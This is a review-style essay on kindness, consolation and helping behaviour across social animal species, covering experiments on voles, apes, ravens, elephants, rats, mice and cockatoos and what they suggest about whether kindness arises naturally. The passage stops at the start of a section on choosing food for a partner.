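# Kindness across social species, and what it shows about how natural kindness is

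## What is being asked, and what would count as kindness?

Many social animals help one another. They share food, groom each other, feed young that are not their own, and in some species pull a companion out of danger. Researchers have studied such behaviour in apes and monkeys, rodents, birds, fish and insects, partly to learn where human kindness came from. The larger question is whether social life tends to produce kindness, or whether kindness is peculiar to a few animals, including humans.

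Two cases show why it is hard to say what counts as kindness. Burkett, Andari and colleagues (2016), in *Oxytocin-dependent consolation behavior in rodents*, reported that prairie voles, small North American rodents that live in lasting pairs, groom a familiar partner more than usual when it returns from receiving a series of light electric shocks. Frank, Schmitt and colleagues (2017), in *Saving the injured*, described an African ant, *Megaponera analis*, that raids termites and carries its wounded nestmates home. Both animals help, but we cannot tell by watching them whether either one cares about the animal it is helping.

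### The terms

Prosocial behaviour is behaviour that benefits another individual, whatever its motive. The vole and the ant both qualify under this definition. In their review of the experiments, *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species*, Marshall-Pescini, Dale and colleagues (2016) note that most authors define helpful acts purely by their costs and benefits, while others hold that concern for the recipient is what makes an act prosocial.

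In biology, altruism means behaviour that lowers the actor's lifetime reproduction and raises another's. The definition is about offspring, so even a bacterium can meet it. Psychologists often use the same word for any act that brings the actor an immediate loss, such as giving up a piece of food. An animal that gives food away today and gets more back next month has been altruistic in the psychologist's sense but not in the biologist's. Its behaviour may instead be reciprocity, which is help given on the condition that the recipient has helped or will help in return.

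To care about another animal is to want it to fare well for its own sake, not merely to do things that benefit it. Kindness is care that extends to individuals who are not close kin and may be unable to repay. A mother rat's devotion to her pups is care but not kindness. A favour done in the expectation of a return is not kindness either, and it need not involve care.

To count as kindness, an act must therefore meet one condition on its recipient and another on its motive. The motive is harder to check. Fieldworkers can usually test whether two animals are related, and see whether one is too old or crippled to be of use to the other.

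### Why a behaviour evolved and what moves the animal

Biologists separate two kinds of cause. The ultimate cause of a behaviour is the reason it evolved, meaning how it helped the animals that had it to reproduce. The proximate cause is what prompts the animal to act now, such as a smell, a hormone, a habit or a feeling. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues list kin selection (help that spreads because it goes to relatives) and reciprocity among the ultimate causes that researchers have proposed for helping. Their list of proximate causes includes empathy and sympathy, but also a liking for company and a wish to stop a begging neighbour from being a nuisance.

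Parental love shows why evidence about how a behaviour evolved does not settle what motivates it. Parental love exists because parents who looked after their children left more descendants. Few parents have that in mind, and their love is no less sincere because of its evolutionary origin. *Putting the altruism back into altruism* (de Waal, 2008) makes the general point that a return benefit can motivate an animal only if the animal experiences it. An animal therefore cannot be motivated by benefits that arrive generations later, in the form of grandchildren.

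People who know all this still confuse the motive for helping with its benefit. Frank told a reporter, in the Cyprus Mail's *Ants march into battle and rescue their wounded comrades*, that the ants do not help "out of the goodness of their hearts", then pointed to the clear benefit for the colony. His conclusion is very probably right, but the benefit doesn't support it. An army also benefits when soldiers carry back their wounded, and that is no reason to doubt that the soldiers care. His team's own experiments are a better argument, because ants also carried home healthy nestmates that the researchers had smeared with the contents of a gland in the jaws. This suggests that a smell is enough, as a proximate cause, to make ants carry a nestmate home.

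The inference also fails in the other direction, because even if we knew that voles care about their partners, we would not know how that care evolved. It might have spread because ancestral voles mostly lived among kin, or because partners who kept each other calm raised more pups. Burkett and colleagues suggest a third possibility, that the mechanisms behind maternal care evolved first and were later directed at adults too.

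### Hamilton's rule

The best-known ultimate explanation of altruism is kin selection, which the biologist W. D. Hamilton set out mathematically in 1964. Relatives carry copies of the same genes. A gene that makes its bearer help relatives can therefore spread through the relatives' offspring, even while it costs the bearer some of its own. Hamilton's rule states when this happens:

$$rb > c$$

Here *c* is the number of offspring the actor gives up, *b* is the number of extra offspring the recipient has as a result, and *r* is the relatedness of the actor and recipient. Relatedness is the chance, above the population average, that the two share a gene by descent. For full siblings *r* is 0.5, because a parent who passed a copy of a gene to one child had an even chance of passing the same copy to the other. For first cousins it is 0.125.

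If an act leaves the actor with one fewer offspring and gives a full sibling three more, then *rb* = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, which is greater than 1, and the gene for helping spreads. If the recipient is a cousin, *rb* = 0.125 × 3 = 0.375, and selection works against the gene. With these numbers, the break-even relatedness is one third. Selection would favor helping a cousin only if the cousin gained more than eight offspring for each one the actor lost.

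Between animals that are no more related than average, *r* is zero and no benefit is large enough, so help to non-kin needs another explanation. Perhaps the helper gets enough in return that it loses nothing over its lifetime. Or the help may be a by-product of a rule of thumb that works well enough among relatives. An animal that helps whoever it grew up with or lives with will mostly help kin, but will sometimes help an unrelated companion just as readily. Burkett's voles would fit such a rule, since they comforted unrelated long-term cagemates and ignored strangers.

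The rule has no term for feelings. It applies in the same way to voles, ants and microbes, so a species can satisfy it whether or not any of its members care.

### Levels of empathy

Researchers mostly try to identify the motive by studying empathy. The most influential scheme in the animal literature comes from the primatologist Frans de Waal and the psychologist Stephanie Preston. It starts from a simple mechanism in which seeing another individual in an emotional state activates the observer's own representations of that state. The simplest result is emotional contagion, in which one animal catches another's fear or distress, as newborn babies cry when they hear other babies cry. In sympathetic concern, the observer also responds to the other's trouble and tries to relieve it. The usual evidence for this is consolation, which is friendly contact that a bystander offers to an individual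 in distress. The next level is targeted helping, which is fitted to the other's needs and requires the helper to take the other's perspective. De Waal and Preston compare these abilities to a Russian doll, with contagion as the innermost figure and every later ability built around it.

Contagion alone falls well short of care, because an animal that catches a neighbour's distress can make itself feel better by leaving. *Bodies in Sync*, in the magazine Natural History, distinguishes by function between empathy, which is a way of gathering information about someone else, and sympathy, which is concern for them and a desire to improve their situation.

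Researchers dispute the levels, and in *Animal empathy reconsidered*, Newen, Griem and colleagues (2026) object mainly to their order. If perspective-taking is built on concern, nobody should have perspective-taking without concern. Yet psychopaths can be good at reading other people and use the skill to harm them, and an anaesthetist can recognise a patient's fear and calm it without sharing it. Preston and others have answered that people with narcissistic disorders, another standard counterexample, can still feel for others, but more weakly or with less motivation. Newen and colleagues accept that such people have this capacity, but doubt that they use it every time they read somebody else correctly. The reverse problem arises with rats, which will free a trapped companion. This looks like targeted helping, although there is almost no evidence that rats can take another's point of view.

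Other schemes also have problems. Yamamoto (2017), in *Primate empathy*, replaces the levels with three factors: matching another's state, understanding it, and behaving prosocially. Newen and colleagues read him as saying that any one factor is enough for empathy, which would mean the rescuing ant has it. They propose instead to score each species on five dimensions, from how well it registers another's emotion to how flexibly it behaves. The vocabulary is also unsettled. Charron, Talbot and Plamondon (2025), in *Exploring rodent prosociality*, treat "emotional contagion" and "sympathetic concern" as two names for one thing, which removes the distinction that matters most for kindness.

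Newen and colleagues include an attitude of care among the components of full human empathy, but drop it from their animal scale because it is mostly inaccessible without language. This is perhaps too pessimistic. Observers cannot see care, but they can rule out simpler explanations. An animal that only wants company should lose interest when helping no longer brings company. One that only wants relief from its own discomfort should be content to walk away, and one that obeys a fixed signal will respond to it even when nobody is in need, as the ants do. When none of these explanations fits and the help changes with the other's need, care becomes the more likely explanation, though never a certain one.

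Criteria based only on behaviour cannot establish whether an act is kind. *Transcriptional predictors of rescue behaviour in ants* gives the standard criteria for rescue, which are that the victim is in immediate danger, that the response suits the situation, that it disadvantages the rescuer in some way, and that it brings the rescuer no direct benefit. These criteria are demanding, yet researchers have reported rescue in 25 species of ant.

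### Shared ancestry and separate evolution

If two species both show signs of care, it matters whether they inherited the trait from a common ancestor, which is called homology, or evolved it separately, which is called convergent evolution. The wings of birds and bats show both. The bones are homologous because birds and bats inherited the same limb, with one bone in the upper arm, two in the forearm and then the digits, from an early four-legged ancestor. That ancestor could not fly, and birds and bats turned the limb into a wing separately, so as wings the two are convergent.

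The distinction affects how strong the evidence from a list of caring species is. Ten species show that a trait evolved ten times only if each evolved it separately; if they all inherited it from one ancestor, it evolved once. Care may well combine old parts and new ones, as the wing does. Burkett and colleagues argue that voles and humans share ancient brain mechanisms for consolation, but they also note that most macaques do not console others. Frank and colleagues regard rescue as convergent, with chemical signals triggering it in insects and empathy triggering it in humans and possibly some other mammals.

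### Three claims about how natural kindness is

Philosophers and biologists have long argued over whether kindness is natural. The question has become pressing because companies are building increasingly powerful artificial minds, and people want to know whether those minds would be kind. Some hope that an artificial agent that learns among other agents, and does well by treating them well, would come to care about them much as humans came to care about each other. Others reply that human kindness grew out of details of human ancestry and human brains that a machine would not share. Both positions depend on how kindness evolved, which can't be tested from the single case of humans, but other animals provide more cases.

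The broad claim is that kindness tends to arise wherever social agents interact repeatedly. The reasoning is that an agent that keeps meeting the same others does better if they trust it, and that caring about them is a dependable way to earn trust, since partners learn to recognize faked concern. If this is right, kindness should appear in most species that live in stable groups, including distantly related ones, however they breed or find food. Finding many species whose members spend years with the same companions but show no concern for them would be strong evidence against the claim.

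On the narrow claim, kindness tends to arise only under particular evolutionary pressures, such as kinship, care of young and interdependence, where one individual's survival or reproduction depends on another's welfare. Species should then differ in kindness according to how they live, even when they are closely related, and distant relatives with similar ways of life should resemble each other. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues lean toward this view. In the studies they reviewed, how closely a primate was related to humans did not predict how prosocial it was, while allomaternal care (care of the young by anyone other than the mother) looked more promising as a predictor. The vole findings also fit this claim, since the closely related meadow vole, which mates promiscuously and has no lasting social bonds, showed no such grooming response.

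The contingency claim is that kindness depends on accidents of particular lineages, so most minds, even evolved ones, would lack it. This is compatible with cooperation being everywhere. On this view, many other things can serve the same function as kindness, such as a reputation for honesty or a chemical alarm, and human ancestors came to care because of how their brains and child-rearing already worked. If so, care, as distinct from help, should have very few separate origins, and most examples of it should share the same inherited basis. The crucial cases are unrelated lineages under the same pressures. Care should appear again in these lineages if the narrow claim is true, but if the contingency claim is true, they should mostly help without caring, as the ants seem to.

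In 2016, Marshall-Pescini and colleagues surveyed the experiments that bear on these claims and found that most of the subjects were primates. Shared care of the young is fairly limited among primates, and cooperative hunting is only sporadic. Such a sample can show that primates differ from one another, but it is poorly suited to showing why.

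## Which animals comfort others in distress?

Consolation is among the easiest signs of care to look for, because most social animals quarrel and an observer can watch what happens next. De Waal and van Roosmalen named the behaviour in 1979. While studying how captive chimpanzees make up after fights, they saw that apes that had taken no part would sometimes embrace the victim afterwards, and they presumed that this calmed the victim. According to Fraser and Bugnyar (2010), in *Do Ravens Show Consolation?*, two teams later tested for a calming effect, and only Fraser's, which studied chimpanzees, found one. National Geographic's *Chimps console each other to reduce stress after fights* describes that study.

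### Measuring consolation

Animals that live together touch and groom each other all day, so a single embrace after a fight is weak evidence of comforting. Researchers therefore usually compare the minutes after a fight with a quiet period. When a fight ends, an observer follows the victim for ten minutes and notes every friendly contact and who began it. For the quiet period, called the matched control, the observer follows the same animal for ten minutes on the next possible day, at about the same hour, when it has not been fighting.

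The two observations form an "attracted" pair if a bystander made friendly contact sooner after the fight than in the control period, or only after the fight. They form a "dispersed" pair if the reverse happened, and a neutral one if there was no difference. If fights had no effect on bystanders, attracted and dispersed pairs would be about equally common. Researchers summarise the excess for each victim as its triadic contact tendency (TCT):

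$$\text{TCT} = \frac{\text{attracted pairs} - \text{dispersed pairs}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

A victim with ten pairs of observations, of which five were attracted, two dispersed and three neutral, has a tendency of 0.3.

The comparison can show that bystanders approach victims more than they otherwise would. The notes also show who touched whom first, which matters because a friend needs no empathy if the victim seeks it out. But Fraser and Bugnyar did not record calls, and they concede that a bird that seemed to come unasked might have been answering a plea. The method also doesn't show whether the victim felt better or why the bystander came. Many researchers therefore call the behaviour "bystander affiliation" until they have evidence that it calms the victim.

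### Apes, ravens and elephants

The longest record of animals consoling others comes from chimpanzees. Romero, Castellanos and de Waal's *Consolation as possible expression of sympathetic concern among chimpanzees* (2010) drew on eight years of observations of roughly 30 animals living outdoors at an American primate centre, according to eScienceCommons' *Hugs go way back in evolution* (2010). The chimpanzees mostly consoled those they were close to. Webb, Romero and colleagues' *Long-term consistency in chimpanzee consolation behaviour reflects empathetic personalities* (2017) followed 44 chimpanzees through more than 3,000 conflict interactions over nearly a decade, and found that some were consistently more inclined to console than others.

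The best-documented study of consolation in bonobos is *Bonobos Respond to Distress in Others* (Clay and de Waal, 2013), which followed 36 animals at a sanctuary in the Democratic Republic of Congo. It used 346 pairs of observations, each matching a period after a bonobo was distressed with a calm control period. On average, bystanders made friendly contact with the victim earlier, or only, after distress in about 54% of a victim's pairs, and earlier, or only, in the control period in 20%. Juveniles consoled more than adults did, which counts against the idea that consolation requires sophisticated reasoning about other minds. Bonobos raised by their mothers also consoled more than orphans did, although only six were mother-raised and all six were juveniles. *Factors shaping socio-emotional trajectories in sanctuary-living bonobos*, which covers a decade of observations, reports the same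 difference.

Clay and de Waal also counted how often victims scratched themselves, a common sign of stress in primates. Victims scratched 0.37 times a minute in control periods, 0.43 times after fights when nobody came to them, and 0.19 times after fights when a bystander did. Friendly contact in control periods brought no such drop, which suggests that contact has a particular effect after a fight. The evidence is tentative, though, because fights on their own did not measurably raise scratching, and the difference between consoled and unconsoled victims narrowly missed significance once the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

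In 2025, *Within-species variation eclipses between-species differences in Pan consolation*, by Brooker, Webb and colleagues, reported that bonobos and chimpanzees consoled others to a similar degree. Researchers had expected bonobos to console more because of their reputation as the gentler ape. The study compared 40 bonobos and 50 chimpanzees, all living in sanctuaries, across 276 fights and other upsets. Consolation varied more among individuals within each species than between the species, and older animals of both species consoled less. The team took no matched controls because earlier work had established that both apes console. All the chimpanzees belonged to one group in Zambia, which cannot represent the species, particularly when groups of wild chimpanzees seem to differ so much.

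Among birds, consolation has been studied most in ravens. Fraser and Bugnyar observed 13 hand-reared ravens in an Austrian aviary, collecting 152 pairs of observations that each compared the period after a conflict with a control period. For the average victim, friendly contact from bystanders came sooner after the conflict in 38% of pairs and sooner in the control period in 15%. The mean contact tendency was 0.21, compared with 0.35 for the bonobos. Bystanders were more likely to preen a victim or sit against it after a violent chase than after a mild threat. They favoured birds with which they had a valuable relationship, measured by preening, sitting together and support in fights. But when the researchers allowed for how friendly two birds normally were, only kinship predicted who consoled whom, and 11 of the 13 birds came from four nests. The study is therefore better evidence of care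 within families than of kindness. Earlier studies had reported similar contact in dogs, wolves and rooks, though in rooks only between mates.

*Asian elephants (Elephas maximus) reassure others in distress* (Plotnik and de Waal, 2014) reports 84 distress events among 26 elephants at a camp in Thailand. Wild elephants seldom fight within their herds, so the study counted any event after which an elephant showed alarm, with its ears forward and tail up, often trumpeting or roaring. In 134 of 183 pairings of a distressed elephant with a bystander, the bystander came unasked and touched the distressed elephant sooner after the event than in a control period. In 7 pairings, the touch came sooner in the control period. Bystanders often put their trunk to the other's mouth or gave a close-range chirping call. Most of these elephants were probably unrelated, since they had come to the camp from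 different places.

The observers could identify what had frightened the first elephant in only 12 of the 84 events, so a helicopter or a dog might have alarmed the whole group, with one animal reacting slightly sooner. Bystanders took on the same alarmed posture in 92% of the pairings that involved touch, and in 37 of the events they also touched each other. The elephants may have been comforting one another or gathering against a threat. Plotnik and de Waal think the delay between the first elephant's reaction and the others' favours comfort, but they accept that both readings are possible and chose the word "reassurance" to avoid prejudging the matter.

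### The prairie vole experiment

An experiment can remove this kind of doubt, because the researcher decides who gets upset and what the bystander knows. Burkett and colleagues separated pairs of prairie voles that lived together. One vole either sat alone in a cage or received five light electric shocks, each with a tone, over 24 minutes. The researchers then put it back with its partner, which had neither felt nor seen the shocks. If the returning vole had received shocks, the partner began grooming it sooner and groomed it for longer. Neither a separation without shocks nor a strange but harmless experience produced an increase.

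The grooming helped calm the shocked voles. Those that rested alone for five minutes after the shocks were more anxious than usual in a maze test, in which nervous rodents avoid the exposed arms. Those that spent the five minutes with their partner were no more anxious than voles that had not been shocked.

The preference for familiar companions appeared only after the shocks. Under normal conditions, mates, siblings, cagemates and strangers groomed each other about equally. Observers did not respond to shocked strangers, so the grooming cannot be a simple reflex to the smell or sight of a stressed vole.

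Observers also matched their partner's state, freezing at the same moments as the shocked vole when the tone played. The match was closest in corticosterone, a stress hormone. When a clear, perforated barrier kept the two apart, the observer's level rose, and the partner's level accounted for 82% of the variation in it. The two levels were unrelated after separations without shocks. Observers that could touch their partner showed no rise in the hormone, which is relevant to whom the grooming was meant to help.

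Finally, the researchers looked for the mechanism. Oxytocin, a hormone with an old role in mammalian mothering, binds to receptors in the brain. When the researchers injected a drug that blocks these receptors, observers still groomed at their ordinary rate but no longer groomed a shocked partner more. The drug had the same effect when injected only into the anterior cingulate cortex, a region linked to empathy in humans, and no effect when injected into the region next to it. The groups were small, with seven to nine voles in each of these last comparisons.

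The drug stopped voles from consoling their partners but left their ordinary friendliness intact, which shows that consoling is more than ordinary friendliness. We can't tell from this what the voles felt, because the drug may have stopped the observer from caring about its partner or from becoming upset in the first place.

Promiscuous meadow voles did not console, but evidence from mice suggests that consolation does not require lifelong pairing. House mice do not form lasting pairs, yet *Paraventricular thalamic nucleus plays a critical role in consolation and anxious behaviors* reports that they groomed cagemates recovering from surgery more than they groomed unfamiliar mice in the same condition. *Mice Cohabiting With Familiar Conspecific in Chronic Stress Condition* also reports more grooming of stressed cagemates, but it notes unexpected grooming among unstressed control mice. Without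 a good baseline, it would have been easy to mistake some of that grooming for consolation.

### Where researchers looked and did not find it

Most monkeys studied so far do not console others. The starkest case is Japanese macaque mothers. According to Fraser and Bugnyar, they did not try to comfort their own young after an attack by another monkey, and showed no sign of distress themselves. Macaques live for years among the same companions, often including kin. If the broad claim that repeated interaction tends to produce kindness is right, they should be among the animals most likely to console.

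Macaques might console others if they were less afraid. In a strict hierarchy, a bystander that approaches a victim may be attacked next. Consistent with this, Brooker and colleagues point out that researchers have found consolation in Tonkean macaques, which are unusually tolerant of one another, but not in more despotic macaques. They also cite two studies of wild chimpanzees. Consolation followed about 22% of fights at Mahale in Tanzania, but only 3.3% at Budongo in Uganda, where the hierarchy is steeper and the rate was no higher than in control periods. Different observers made these counts, so the comparison is rough. Fear of the aggressor could also explain why the macaque mothers didn't go to their infants, but it is less clear why it would keep them from looking upset.

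At least some monkeys can comfort others in distress. De Oliveira Terceiro, Willems and colleagues (2021), in *Monkey see, monkey feel?*, studied marmosets, small South American monkeys that raise their young with help from the whole group. A marmoset that met an agitated group member, recognisable by the raised hair on its tail, was more likely to become agitated itself. The calmer animals also made the friendly approaches, without being prompted by the agitated one. This fits the narrow claim, which ties kindness to pressures such as shared care of young.

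Jackdaws are a poor fit for the narrow claim that animals console the partners they depend on. These small crows pair for life, and each bird's breeding success depends heavily on its mate, so they should console each other. Hooper, Meekins and colleagues (2021), in *Wild jackdaws respond to their partner's distress, but not with consolation*, found that males noticed when their mate was stressed, but tended to visit her and make friendly contact less often. Perhaps a stressed female in the wild is a sign of danger near the nest, or perhaps she does better undisturbed. Ravens in an aviary have fewer reasons to stay away. Hooper and colleagues say that no earlier study of consolation in the wild had controlled for the main confounding factors, which should make us cautious about all the captive results.

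Consolation may also be limited to certain kinds of distress. *On the nature of grief*, a 2026 review, finds no reliable observations of group-living animals consoling the bereaved, apart from preliminary evidence in chimpanzees.

### Self-interested explanations

A bystander might approach a victim to protect itself, since animals that lose a fight sometimes attack whoever is nearby and a friendly gesture could prevent this. In one captive population of chimpanzees, the bystanders that approached victims were those most at risk. If self-protection were the general explanation, consolers should be the victim's likely targets. Among Fraser and Bugnyar's ravens, however, victims attacked bystanders no more after fights than at other times, and the birds that consoled had secure relationships with the victim. Consoling also carried some risk, since in six of 64 cases another raven, usually the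 original aggressor, attacked the consoler within the ten minutes. Among the bonobos, victims that lashed out mostly hit adolescent males and juvenile females, and these did not console after being hit. Self-protection cannot explain consoling among the voles, because there was no fight and so nobody to appease.

Bystanders might also be making peace on the aggressor's behalf. Female baboons seem to do this, and a friendly grunt from the aggressor's relative can restore tolerance between the opponents. A bystander doing this should be closer to the aggressor than to the victim, but ravens that consoled victims were closer to the victim. The evidence from bonobos is mixed. If consolation were a substitute for peacemaking, it should be more likely when the opponents had not made up. Clay and de Waal found the opposite, but *Bonobos Protect and Console Friends and Kin* reports the expected pattern.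 The latter paper also distinguishes comfort from protection. Contact between a victim and a bystander made another attack less likely regardless of who started the contact, but the victim's anxiety returned to normal only when the bystander started it.

The idea that consolers are protecting a valuable relationship is harder to dismiss. Chimpanzees, bonobos, ravens and voles all favour relatives or familiar companions, as we would expect whether they were investing in allies or cared about their friends. Both explanations could be true, since consolation could have evolved because it helps animals keep allies, while concern motivates them in the moment. But the preference limits what we can learn about kindness from consolation, because kindness has to reach individuals who may be unable to repay it. A vole that ignores a stressed stranger does not meet that condition, and neither does a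 chimpanzee that embraces its regular grooming partner, even if its concern is sincere.

The most serious rival explanation is that consolers are calming themselves. An animal that has caught another's distress may touch the victim because touching is soothing, or because the victim then stops screaming. Romero argues in Scientific American's *Simian Solicitude* that a chimpanzee that wanted only to relieve its own distress would probably turn away from the victim. This is a good argument for apes with room to leave, such as Clay and de Waal's bonobos, whose forest enclosures covered at least 15 hectares. It does not apply to the voles, which were shut in a cage with the partner that was upsetting them. Their hormone levels even suggest that grooming calmed the groomer, since corticosterone rose only in observers that could not touch their partner.

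Still, an animal may feel relief after consoling another without having done it for that reason. Parents feel better when a baby stops crying, but few people conclude that they picked it up for their own comfort. To test whether voles console for their own relief or for their partner's sake, an experimenter would have to give the observer an easy escape, such as a quiet compartment where it couldn't smell or hear its partner, and see whether it stayed to groom. Experiments on rescue come closer to this test because the helper can often keep its distance from the victim.

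## Do animals help because another is in need?

To test whether animals help because another is in need, researchers give an animal a way to help and remove its other reasons for helping. In most experiments, the animal can do one of three things: free a trapped partner, hand over a tool or token the partner needs, or choose between food for itself alone and food for both. All three designs need a control to show that the animal understands what its action does for the partner, because an animal that likes opening doors will sometimes free a companion by accident.

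### The trapped rat

Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011), in *Helping a cagemate in need*, shut a rat in a narrow tube in the middle of an arena and let its cagemate roam outside. The free rat could open the tube by tipping its door to one side, which took some force, and nobody taught it how. Over 12 daily sessions, 23 of the 30 free rats learned to open the tube and did so regularly, after about a week. Only 5 of 40 rats became regular openers in the main controls, where the tube held a toy rat or was empty, in some cases with a cagemate behind a perforated screen.

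The rats that opened the door seemed to do so deliberately. At first they used several methods and froze when the door fell over, but in the second half of the experiment they used the same method each time and no longer froze. They might still have been trying to stop the trapped rat's alarm calls. The researchers think this unlikely because only about 15% of their sound samples contained such calls. Among males, however, 20–27% of samples contained them in the first three days, before most rats had learned to open the door, so the calls may have helped draw the males to the tube.

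To test how much rats value freeing a cagemate, the team added a second tube containing five chocolate chips. From the sixth day, rats opened the two tubes equally quickly, whereas rats given a chocolate tube and an empty one opened the chocolate tube sooner. Rats that freed a cagemate ate 3.5 chips on average and the cagemate ate the rest, while rats with no cagemate to free ate 4.8. Newen and colleagues discuss an adapted version in which a hungry rat frees its cagemate before going for the chocolate, but in the actual experiment the rats had unlimited food at home and were no quicker to reach the cagemate than the chocolate.

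The sharing itself is doubtful. In *Failure to Find Altruistic Food Sharing in Rats* (2021), Wan, Kirkman and colleagues let three rats press one lever for sugar pellets and another to release a familiar rat for 30 seconds. When the rats had plenty to eat at home, they chose food and company about equally often. But they released the other rat while there was still food for it to eat on only 1% of the occasions when they could have. Three rats is a very small sample, and the trapped rats had practised leaving the tube many times, so they may not have been very distressed. But the study defined sharing better than the original experiment, which counted any chocolate a freed rat ate as shared, even if the rat that freed it had merely failed to eat fast enough.

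### Company or concern

Rats like company, so a rat might open the tube to gain a companion. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues tried to rule this out by rebuilding the arena so that the trapped rat could leave only into a separate space. Nine rats kept freeing their cagemates for about four weeks, although the pairs could not meet afterwards. The same rats stopped opening the tube when it was empty.

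But these nine rats had already spent 12 days in the original arena, where opening the door brought them company. In a later experiment described by Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, rats without such experience took longer to open the door when the trapped rat came out into a separate area than when it came out into theirs. Rats also kept trying to open a door that never opened, which looks more like habit than rescue. In the same experiments, freed rats often went back into the tube, so they cannot have found it very unpleasant by then. The rats tested with toys and empty tubes in the original study were separate animals, so Marshall-Pescini and colleagues are mistaken to extend the objection about earlier experience to all its control rats.

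If the nine rats had only been repeating a habit, they should have kept opening the empty tube too. This is a good reply, but *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?* reports that other rats used to freeing a partner did keep opening the tube when it was empty. In *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) dealt with the problem of learning by training rats to open the door before any rat was inside. The rats then opened it faster and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, which shows that the cagemate mattered to them but doesn't show why it did.

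A better approach is to vary the partner's need while keeping the chance of company the same. Rats dislike being immersed in water, so researchers have put one rat in a pool and let another release it to dry ground. Schwartz, Silberberg and colleagues found that rats preferred to release a wet rat over one that was already dry, as expected if they were concerned for it. But in five further experiments, the researchers traced this preference to the company of the released rat and the nearness of the pool. *Why help others?*, a review of helping in rodents and young children, cites a similar result in prairie voles, which were less inclined to open a door for their partner when it was not in water. The pool may have attracted the voles too.

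Experiments on avoiding harm provide the strongest evidence against the company explanation. Charron and colleagues describe a task in which a rat chose between two levers that both delivered sugar. Rats pressed one lever less once it also began to shock a neighbouring rat, even though the neighbour was there whichever lever they chose. They stopped avoiding that lever when it gave three pellets and the harmless one gave only one. In a later version, a rat could spare its neighbour only by going without food, and females gave more shocks than males. This is surprising because in the trapped-rat experiment all six females freed their cagemates, while about a third of the males did not.

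Rats therefore respond to another rat's trouble, at least when they give up little by doing so. Their motive is less clear, because a squealing neighbour is unpleasant to be near. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues think the motive appears to be empathy, and call their results strong evidence for its biological roots. But they consider the simplest explanation to be that rats act to end distress, whether the trapped rat's or their own, and a rat that wants only to end its own distress need not care about the other. A rat that wants company may also be concerned for the other rat. Someone who bails a friend out of jail gets the friend's company back, and we wouldn't usually take that as proof of selfishness. But we can't use the rats' behaviour to separate the two motives. *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* examines how that behaviour also depends on whom the rats have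 lived with.

### Mice and unconscious companions

An unconscious animal cannot call for help or offer much company, so calls for help and a desire for company are weaker explanations when another animal attends to it. Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, discusses a study in *Science* in which mice investigated the mouth of an unconscious cagemate and pulled its tongue out. The researchers presented this as a possible rescue attempt.

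*Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* describes a similar experiment. Twelve mice met an anaesthetised cagemate in an open arena, and nine met a toy mouse. The mice with a cagemate spent more time in the middle of the arena, but those with a toy did not. Both groups covered about the same distance, so the first group was not just more excited. The bystanders' attention helped rouse the anaesthetised mice through a connection between the tongue and the brain.

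Arakawa asks whether the mice intend to revive their companions, and reasonably warns against reading human motives into impressive behaviour. As with the rescuing ants, the fact that the behaviour helps does not show that the animals intend to help. The bystanders in the second experiment had no experience of anaesthesia, so they could not have learned that handling the tongue wakes a mouse. They may have been exploring a strangely limp companion, or mice may have an inborn response to one. Even a mouse that stopped as soon as its companion stirred might have been following a reflex triggered by limpness.

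Mice groom distressed companions and lick each other's wounds, and both can ease the recipient's pain or distress, according to *Experience-dependent modulation of prosocial touch in mice*. The evidence of concern would be stronger if a mouse used licking, grooming and tongue-pulling each where it was useful than if it did only one of them. Mice will also chew through the paper lid of a tube and free a companion trapped inside, but *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes this to an interest in the tube.

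### Passing a tool or a token

When one animal passes an object to another, the two can stay in separate compartments, so the helper gains no extra company. But many animals push objects through gaps for fun, so researchers repeat the test without a partner, and again with a partner that has no use for the object. An animal that is trying to help should push the object through less often in both cases. Researchers can also offer several objects, only one of them useful, to test whether the helper knows what the partner needs.

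Laumer, Massen and colleagues (2021), in *Individual Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping*, tested eight Goffin's cockatoos, parrots that readily use tools in captivity. One bird had a ball, a stick and two useless objects. Its partner had a food box that opened either only with the ball or only with the stick. As a group, the cockatoos were no more likely to pass the right tool when a partner was there to use it. But three of the eight passed it in most test trials, and more often than when the next compartment was empty. These three passed the right tool just as often whichever box the partner had, so they seem to have adjusted to what was needed.

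The three successful cockatoos may have had help from their partners. Partners sometimes put their heads through the window or reached towards the right tool, and the successful birds' partners did this more when they had a box to open. A cockatoo could have passed whatever its partner was reaching for without working out what the box required. It would still have been responding to what its partner wanted, but in a simpler way than the experiment was designed to find.

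Two other experiments with birds used tokens that could be exchanged with a person for food. Laumer and colleagues summarise one by Brucks and von Bayern, in which a few African grey parrots passed tokens to a partner more often in the test than in the controls, while blue-headed macaws, which are also parrots, did not. *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* (Massen, Lambert and colleagues, 2015) reports the other, in which eight young ravens received bottle tops that only the bird in the next compartment could trade for dog food. The ravens passed 16 of 320 tokens to that bird, ten of them from a single male, and passed 13 when the compartment was empty.

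The ravens traded 318 of 320 tokens when they could trade for themselves, so they knew that tokens could get them food. But nobody had taught them to pass a token through the mesh, and they may not have understood that doing so would get their partner fed. As we saw, ravens in another aviary comforted the losers of fights, so this test isn't enough to conclude that ravens are indifferent to one another.

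Results are most contradictory for chimpanzees. In one experiment, a chimpanzee could hand a tool to a partner that needed it to get juice. According to Marshall-Pescini and colleagues, the helper responded when the partner gestured to it, but not when the partner tried to reach the juice. Laumer and colleagues describe a follow-up that mixed the useful tools with five useless objects. The chimpanzees chose a useful tool more often than chance, especially when they could see into the partner's compartment. They can apparently recognise what another ape needs, but often wait to be asked. In a later study, the only chimpanzees to pass tools were a mother and daughter. Bonobos have given nuts to a companion, but not the stone it needed to crack nuts of its own.

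Experimenters can also misread a request. A partner that rattles a chain or points at a tool may be showing what it wants, or may only be drawing the helper's attention to an object the helper has earned food with before. Marshall-Pescini and colleagues point out that few studies report whether their animals routinely hand objects to keepers for treats. In one experiment, capuchin monkeys dropped as many tokens into the next compartment when it was empty as when another monkey was waiting there.

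### Choosing for a partner

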